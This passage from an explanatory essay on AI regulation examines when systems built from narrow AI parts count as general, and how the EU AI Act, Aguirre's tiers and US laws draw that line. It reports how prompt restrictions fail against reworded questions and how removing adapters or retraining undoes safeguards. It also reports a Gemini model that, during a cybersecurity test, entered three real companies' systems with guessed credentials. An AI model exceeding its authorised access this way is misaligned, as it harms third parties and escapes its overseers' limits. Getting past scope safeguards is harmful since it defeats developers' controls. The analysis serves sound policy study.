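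The last figure shows that a prompt can work well against ordinary off-topic questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to look relevant, Qwen-3 refused only 29 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even if a model refused every off-topic question, that would show only that it doesn't answer them under this prompt, whereas a depth estimator can't answer them at all.

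Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared prompting with further training as ways to make older, smaller models refuse unrelated requests. In tests on mathematics and programming, a model given only a prompt refused 28 percent of unrelated requests of kinds missing from the training examples. A model trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the internal processing of unwanted requests, refused 96 percent. Both wrongly refused about 16 percent of relevant requests.

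In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activity in each layer of a model with and without a given prompt, and counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 14 models, prompts that restricted a model to a subject area changed 26 percent of the layers on average, with large differences between models. Prompts that assigned a character, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50 percent. Safety instructions changed 7 percent, about the same as prompts with almost no content.

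A small internal change in the right place may be enough to produce a refusal, so this alone doesn't show that prompts with small internal effects are ineffective. But Usama and Chang also found that models with more changed layers tended to change their answers more.

Restrictions in the weights are stronger but not permanent. The small grammar model learned its job through an adapter, a set of extra weights that developers train without changing the original model. If the adapter is still a separate file, anyone with the files can leave it out and use the general model underneath. Cutting parts out of a network doesn't reliably remove a skill either. Michaud and colleagues cut as much as they could from a small network while keeping one skill, but a little training often recovered some of another. An extra training step designed to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer parts of the network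 prevented this recovery.

Leaving material out of the original training makes a model's narrowness harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on the unfiltered data. They still lacked knowledge of the subject after as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on it, while people can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred.

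### From narrow parts to a narrow system

A system isn't necessarily narrow just because all its parts are. Assuming that it must be is the fallacy of composition. A parking garage might use one model to find license plates in pictures and another to read the characters, with a fixed program that sends every picture through both. That whole system is narrow, like its parts. Drexler's collection of services would also consist of limited parts, but it is supposed to extend itself to almost any task. Whether or not anyone can build it, the limits of the individual parts don't rule it out.

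According to Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst in *The fallacies of composition and division*, we can safely infer that a whole shares a property with its parts, or the parts with the whole, only if the property meets two conditions. It must be absolute, meaning that it involves no comparison with a standard, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. Being green meets both conditions, so a heap of green peas is green. A farm machine made of light parts may still be heavy, because people judge machines and parts by different standards. Edible ingredients may not make an edible meal, since someone has to combine them properly.

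Whether a component counts as narrow depends on what it is compared with and how the components are arranged. HuggingGPT's 24 task types are a wide range compared with a depth estimator's, but a small one compared with GPT-5's. Arrangement matters because the same specialists can do far more when one can use another's output.

A system of narrow parts really is narrow if three further things are true:

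- The list of parts is complete. In HuggingGPT, people who say that every part is narrow have usually forgotten ChatGPT.
- The tasks of the parts add up to a small range. The switchboard with 10,000 specialists fails here if generality means coverage.
- The connections allow only a few fixed sequences, and nothing in the system can invent new ones or add new parts.

The garage meets all three conditions. Anyone who has checked them has good reason to call it narrow, but part of that reason is how the models are connected, which they couldn't learn by inspecting each model separately.

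### From a general system to general parts

The opposite mistake, the fallacy of division, is to conclude that every part of a general system is general. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of a cabinet, which may be irresolute because its ministers, all very resolute, want different things. Similarly, HuggingGPT can take requests about text, pictures and sound, but its object detector only detects objects.

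If a system sends every request to five general language models and returns the most common answer, its component models are as general as the system. But we know that each model can handle the full range of requests from testing it separately, and the system's generality adds nothing to that evidence. The Virtual Lab had both general and narrow components. Its agents were general because they were all copies of GPT-4o, but they used AlphaFold-Multimer, which is narrow.

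If a system handles a request that nobody prepared it for, its success must come from one part, several parts together or a person who helps. Finding out which requires removal and swap tests like those researchers have run on controllers and harnesses.

A single general part can make a whole system general, but only if the connections between parts don't restrict its inputs or outputs too much. If a controller can forward any request to GPT-5 unchanged and return the reply, the system can do almost everything that GPT-5 can. If the company that sorts complaints instead put a general model behind a program that accepts only "urgent" or "not urgent" as output, the system would be narrow even though the model inside it is general. Calling the model narrow because the system is narrow would be the fallacy of division again.

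### Whether a controller changes the models it calls

A specialist model does not become more general when a language model can call it, because the connection does not change its weights. AlphaFold and Visual ChatGPT's depth estimator each do the same job whether a person or a language model calls them. People sometimes also worry that the connection makes a specialist more dangerous, which is a separate question.

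The claim about danger is harder to dismiss, because danger depends on who uses a model and for what, and a controller can change both. It can let people use the specialist without knowing its file formats, make each use faster, and pass the specialist's output straight to other tools.

A fictional example separates two of these effects. Suppose 10 biologists at an institute know how to run a protein model, and each prediction takes them two hours to prepare and read. Together they can make 40 predictions in an eight-hour day. With a controller, each prediction takes two minutes and all 100 members of staff can request one, so the institute could make 24,000 a day. That is 600 times as many, a factor of 60 from speed and a factor of 10 from the number of users, but the predictions are no more accurate. If the controller also sends each result to a program that designs new proteins, the combined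 system can do something the protein model could not do alone.

The results that Su and colleagues report for ToolOrchestra allow a similar separation with real numbers, though for the controller instead of the specialists. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to more models raised Qwen3-8B's score far more than training did. The same is true of FRAMES and of *τ*²-Bench, which tests whether a system makes the right function calls. Scores are in percent:

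| Test | Qwen3-8B, basic tools | Qwen3-8B, full pool | Orchestrator-8B, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 26.5 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| *τ*²-Bench | 40.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |

Only access changes between the first two columns, and the score rises by 42.4 points on FRAMES and 31.6 on *τ*²-Bench. Changing only the model, as in the last two columns, adds 7.4 and 7.9 points. The split might differ if the training had come first, but someone who saw only the first and last scores could easily credit the whole improvement to a better model.

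O'Brien and colleagues found the same kind of effect with potentially dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models had not learned the missing biology, but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had found it. Access to such a tool could therefore give the system knowledge that the developers had kept out of the weights. The experiment is only indirect evidence about a controller that operates a specialist scientific model, because the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and the tool supplied text to a language model.

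Access through a controller can also make a specialist safer. A company that offers a protein model only through a controller can refuse suspicious requests and keep records of the rest, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. How much a controller changes the danger depends on what people could already do. If the model was already free to download, a controller mostly helps an experienced biologist work faster, while it may give a beginner a first real chance to use the model. To measure this, researchers would have to give the same people the same specialist with and without a controller and compare what they achieve.

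The specialist itself changes only if someone modifies it, for instance by retraining it on the controller's requests. Its earlier test results may then no longer describe it, and its developers would have to retest what it can do alone.

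## Where a rule on general AI could draw its line

Lawmakers who want to treat narrow AI more leniently than general AI could judge each component separately, only the controller, or the assembled system. They could also focus on the party that assembles or operates the system. People who agree about what every part of a product can do may still disagree about whether the rule applies, because they draw the line in different places.

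Three systems can serve as test cases. The first is HuggingGPT. The second is a startup's product whose 8-billion-parameter controller sends most of its work over the internet to other companies' general models, much as ToolOrchestra does. The third is a hospital agent like the oncology system, in which a general language model directs narrow models that read scans and tissue slides. Suppose the hospital's software accepts only questions about the hospital's own cancer patients.

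| What the rule looks at | HuggingGPT | Startup's product | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | ChatGPT is general, most specialists are narrow | The called models are general, and probably the controller too | The language model is general, the imaging models are narrow |
| Only the controller | General | General if it can write, narrow if it can only pick a model | General |
| The assembled system | General | General | Narrow, if the restriction holds |
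| The responsible party | The researchers, or whoever runs the system | The startup | The hospital or its supplier |

### Judging each component

A component rule covers ChatGPT but not the object detector, regardless of who connects the two. It is also fairly easy to check, because a developer can test a model before releasing it and the result remains valid until someone changes the weights.

A component rule does not cover abilities that exist only when parts are combined. It would not cover the switchboard with 10,000 specialists, because no part of that system is general. It also would not cover a collection of narrow services that could extend itself in the way Drexler imagines.

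The rule may also cover too much. A company that uses a general model only to mark complaints as urgent or not would have the same duties as one that offers the model to the public. That is a mistake if the rule is about what customers can do with the product, but less clearly so if it is about what a thief could do with the weights.

### Judging only the controller

A rule on the controller gives the same result for HuggingGPT as a component rule and requires testing only one model. But it classifies the hospital agent as general, even though that system discusses only cancer.

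The startup's product shows a more serious weakness in the rule. If its controller is a language model that can write, the rule covers the controller, which answers few hard questions correctly, but not the far more capable models behind it. If the controller can only output a score for each model, as in TRINITY, it counts as narrow and the rule doesn't cover the product at all, even though the product could still do almost everything the models on its list can do. A company could redesign a product this way just to avoid the rule, by moving the planning from the controller to the models it calls.

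Inspectors might also disagree about which model is the controller. In the Virtual Lab, for example, several copies of one language model planned the work together in meetings. The controller is the weakest place to draw the line, because a rule that depends on which model is called the controller is easy to avoid and hard to check.

### Judging the assembled system

A system rule covers HuggingGPT and the startup's product because of what users can do with them. Only a system rule could classify the hospital agent as narrow, since the agent is a general model limited by the software around it. Inspectors would have to test that software, because a restriction written only in a prompt may fail. In OffTopicEval, Qwen-3's prompt restrictions often failed when researchers reworded the questions.

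A rule that applies to systems misses general models that nobody has yet built into a system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may build systems from them, and by then it is too late to change what the model learned. The rule could also cover too much, because a shop that connects a general language model to its calendar has built a general system.

Checking a system is difficult because each test result applies to only one combination of parts. Changing the harness alone can change a score a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A company that offers three controllers, four harnesses and ten pools has 120 systems to test. If a pool includes tools on other companies' servers, the system can also change when the company itself has changed nothing.

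### Holding a party responsible

A rule that names a responsible party establishes who is accountable for a system but not whether the system is general, so it has to be combined with one of the other lines.

It is sensible to hold the startup responsible for its product because it decides how to split up requests and where to send the pieces, while each company whose model it calls sees only some of those pieces. The hospital knows its patients and can require a doctor to check every recommendation. But neither can retrain the language model it uses, and if only they are liable, the model's developer has less reason to make the model safe.

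Authorities can easily find a company that sells a product under its own name. They would have more trouble with a system like HuggingGPT if its makers published the code, because everyone who ran it would become an operator, and few of them could pay compensation for serious harm.

### Aguirre's tiers and safe harbors

Aguirre proposes strict (no-fault) liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. This liability would also be "joint and several", so everyone responsible for a product would be liable for the harm it causes and they would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

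A developer would return to ordinary liability by qualifying for any of five safe harbors:

- *Low compute*: the developer trained and runs the model with an amount of computation below a set threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps Aguirre proposes.
- *Weak*: the AI is roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- *Narrow*: it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that it was designed and trained for.
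- *Passive*: it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- *Guaranteed*: there is a proof that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

A developer could qualify for the low-compute harbor with credible estimates. For the other harbors, the developer would write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the AI meets the harbor's condition. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

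Aguirre also proposes five tiers of regulation:

| Tier | AI in this tier | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
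| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition on RT-4 systems would last until an international agreement lifted the cap. AlphaFold would fall into RT-1 because it is one of Aguirre's examples of strong intelligence without strong generality. He says an expert AI system for virology should probably go into a higher, more strictly regulated tier, even if it is narrow and passive.

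His wording does not make clear whether the tiers apply to models or systems. The liability rules refer to an "advanced AI system". Most of the tiers refer to "AI", but the highest refers to "any model". His definition of strong generality also mentions tasks for which "the model" was not specifically trained.

The difference matters most for the composite systems Aguirre recommends. If each component were judged separately, all of them might stay below RT-3, and some would qualify as narrow. But the whole system would be strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, or in RT-3 if it also acted with high autonomy. Aguirre describes these systems as strictly controllable, so he may expect them to avoid strict liability through a guarantee of safety rather than because their parts are narrow.

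### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. Recital 97 gives legal certainty as the reason. A model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. The rules for general-purpose models still apply to a model inside a system.

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI *system* must be based on a general-purpose model and be able to serve a variety of purposes. Recital 100 adds that this ability should result from integrating the model.

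HuggingGPT and the startup's product meet both conditions. The hospital agent contains a general-purpose model but arguably serves only one purpose, so it may not be a general-purpose system. The switchboard cannot be a general-purpose system, however many specialists it has, because it is not based on a general-purpose model. A system therefore needs a general-purpose model to meet the definition, but it can still fall outside the definition if its other parts limit what it can be used for.

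Under the Act, the requirements for a system depend mainly on its use rather than on whether it is general-purpose. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, for example, and systems for certain sensitive uses count as high-risk and have to meet much stricter requirements. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

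### How the Commission identifies a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) gives developers no simple way to tell whether their model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

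The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality. It chose compute because a developer can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Language is on the list because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

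A model below the mark still counts as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well, and a model above it does not if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' examples of narrow models include those for transcribing speech, sharpening images, filling in missing parts of pictures, playing chess and predicting the weather. These stay outside the rules even if their training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the mark. The final test is therefore what a model can do, so HuggingGPT's object detectors and the hospital's imaging models would be exempt.

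Image generators are harder to classify. The Commission thinks they may be general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures, whereas Aguirre lists them among systems without strong generality. One of the guidelines' examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, trained with about 10²³ operations, which is almost exactly the threshold. A model that draws flowers for a system like Visual ChatGPT could therefore be general-purpose under the guidelines and narrow in Aguirre's scheme.

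A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, a significant change is one that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

Later versions of a developer's own model all count as the same model if they come from one large pre-training run. It is somewhat unclear how this applies when a company trains its own general model to do one narrow job. The new version may be unable to do anything else, which is a reason to exempt it, but the Commission would regard it as a later stage of a general-purpose model.

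The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may later use benchmarks as well as compute. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2026) similarly favor defining foundation models by general-purpose capabilities that standardized evaluations can measure.

### The Digital Omnibus and guidance on agents

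The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definitions of general-purpose models and systems did not change.

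The amendment did change who supervises assembled systems. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), this is meant to make supervision more coherent, since the Commission already has sole responsibility for the models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including products that fall under certain EU product laws.

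Two products that work the same way can therefore have different supervisors. If OpenAI sold an agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise both the agent and the model. The startup's product uses other companies' models, so a national authority would supervise the product, while the AI Office supervised the models it calls. A national authority would also supervise the hospital agent. If the agent counted as a medical device, a national authority would supervise it even if the language model's developer had built all of it, because medical devices are among the excepted products.

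The Act has no separate category for AI agents. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. Rules for models can therefore take some account of what a model can do when connected to other things. But the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 20, 2026, and none of them is specifically about agents.

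### Definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law's main duties concern "frontier" models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The reference to design makes the developer's intention part of the test, while the EU definition depends on what the model can do. A model that turned out more general than its developer planned would more clearly count as general under the EU definition.

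The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, whether or not they were general. It also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate them. Later amendments brought the Act's terms close to California's. Both states apply their thresholds to individual models, so connecting a smaller controller to a frontier model does not make the controller a frontier model.

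### The training compute of a small controller

Training compute can be estimated with a formula that the Commission's guidelines recommend for many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

- *C* is the number of operations used in training.
- *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, counted again each time the model trains on them.

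Qwen3-8B, the model from which Su and colleagues trained their controller, has about 8 billion parameters, and its developers report training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 17 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, about a sixth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and less than a fiftieth of California's threshold.

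Suppose the startup trains Qwen3-8B further to direct other models. Under the one-third rule, it would become the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if that training used about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is roughly 12 trillion tokens for a model of this size. Su and colleagues used only about 4,000 synthetic training tasks, so a startup that followed their example would almost certainly stay far below the limit.

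Giving the controller access to other models changes none of these figures, even though that access accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on Humanity's Last Exam.

Under the EU rules, the provider of each called model has its own duties, but no provider has to assess the combination as a model. Suppose two models each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a company merged their weights into one model, it would have to add the two figures under the guidelines, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would bring a presumption of systemic risk. It would not have to add them if it instead connected the two models through a controller.

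For each answer an AI gives, Aguirre would count the compute used to train and run every neural network that contributed to it, including called models. If the startup's controller called a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total for that answer would be at least 5.2 × 10²⁵, about 97 percent of it from the called model. Read literally, his definition would also add the called model's training compute to the controller's own if the controller had learned from that model's answers.

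But adding up compute can greatly exaggerate what a combination of models can do. SciOrch's controller could call 16 commercial models. If each had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations and all had contributed to one answer, the total would be 8 × 10²⁶, close to Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. Yet SciOrch scored only about two points higher than the best single model.

The startup would also need figures that other companies rarely publish. Aguirre proposes that developers eventually attach a cryptographically verified total to every output, so the startup could add up the totals without knowing how anyone trained their models. Until such a system exists, regulators could check the sum only by asking each company.

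### Certainty for developers and evidence from whole systems

A rule that applies to each component separately gives developers certainty. A research group that publishes a mutation detector can know on the day of release whether the rules for general AI apply to it. If the answer depended on other people's systems, the detector could become subject to those rules without changing, because someone else had described it to a controller. Its makers might withdraw it to be safe, and hospitals would lose a useful tool.

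Component rules are also easier to enforce, because far fewer companies train leading general models than connect them to other things. In systems like the startup's, these rules apply to the called models, which supply most of the ability.

The best argument for system rules is that people use systems, and a system's abilities can change a great deal while every model in it stays the same. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test at Google. It found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. The model could not have done this without an internet connection, so a test of the model alone would have missed the danger.

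A system rule can also give developers a reason to restrict a general model well. The hospital's supplier could qualify for lighter requirements by showing that its agent handles only cancer cases. Under a component rule, the language model inside the agent counts as general however well it is restricted, so better restrictions would not lighten the supplier's requirements.

Lawmakers could use both kinds of rule if an exemption for a narrow component did not extend to the systems that include it. The makers of the mutation detector would have no new duties, while the seller of the hospital agent would have to show what the whole agent can do. The EU's approach is similar, but its requirements for a system depend mostly on the system's purpose, not its capabilities. If the startup's product has no high-risk or prohibited use, the startup has few duties beyond transparency, however capable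 the combined system is.
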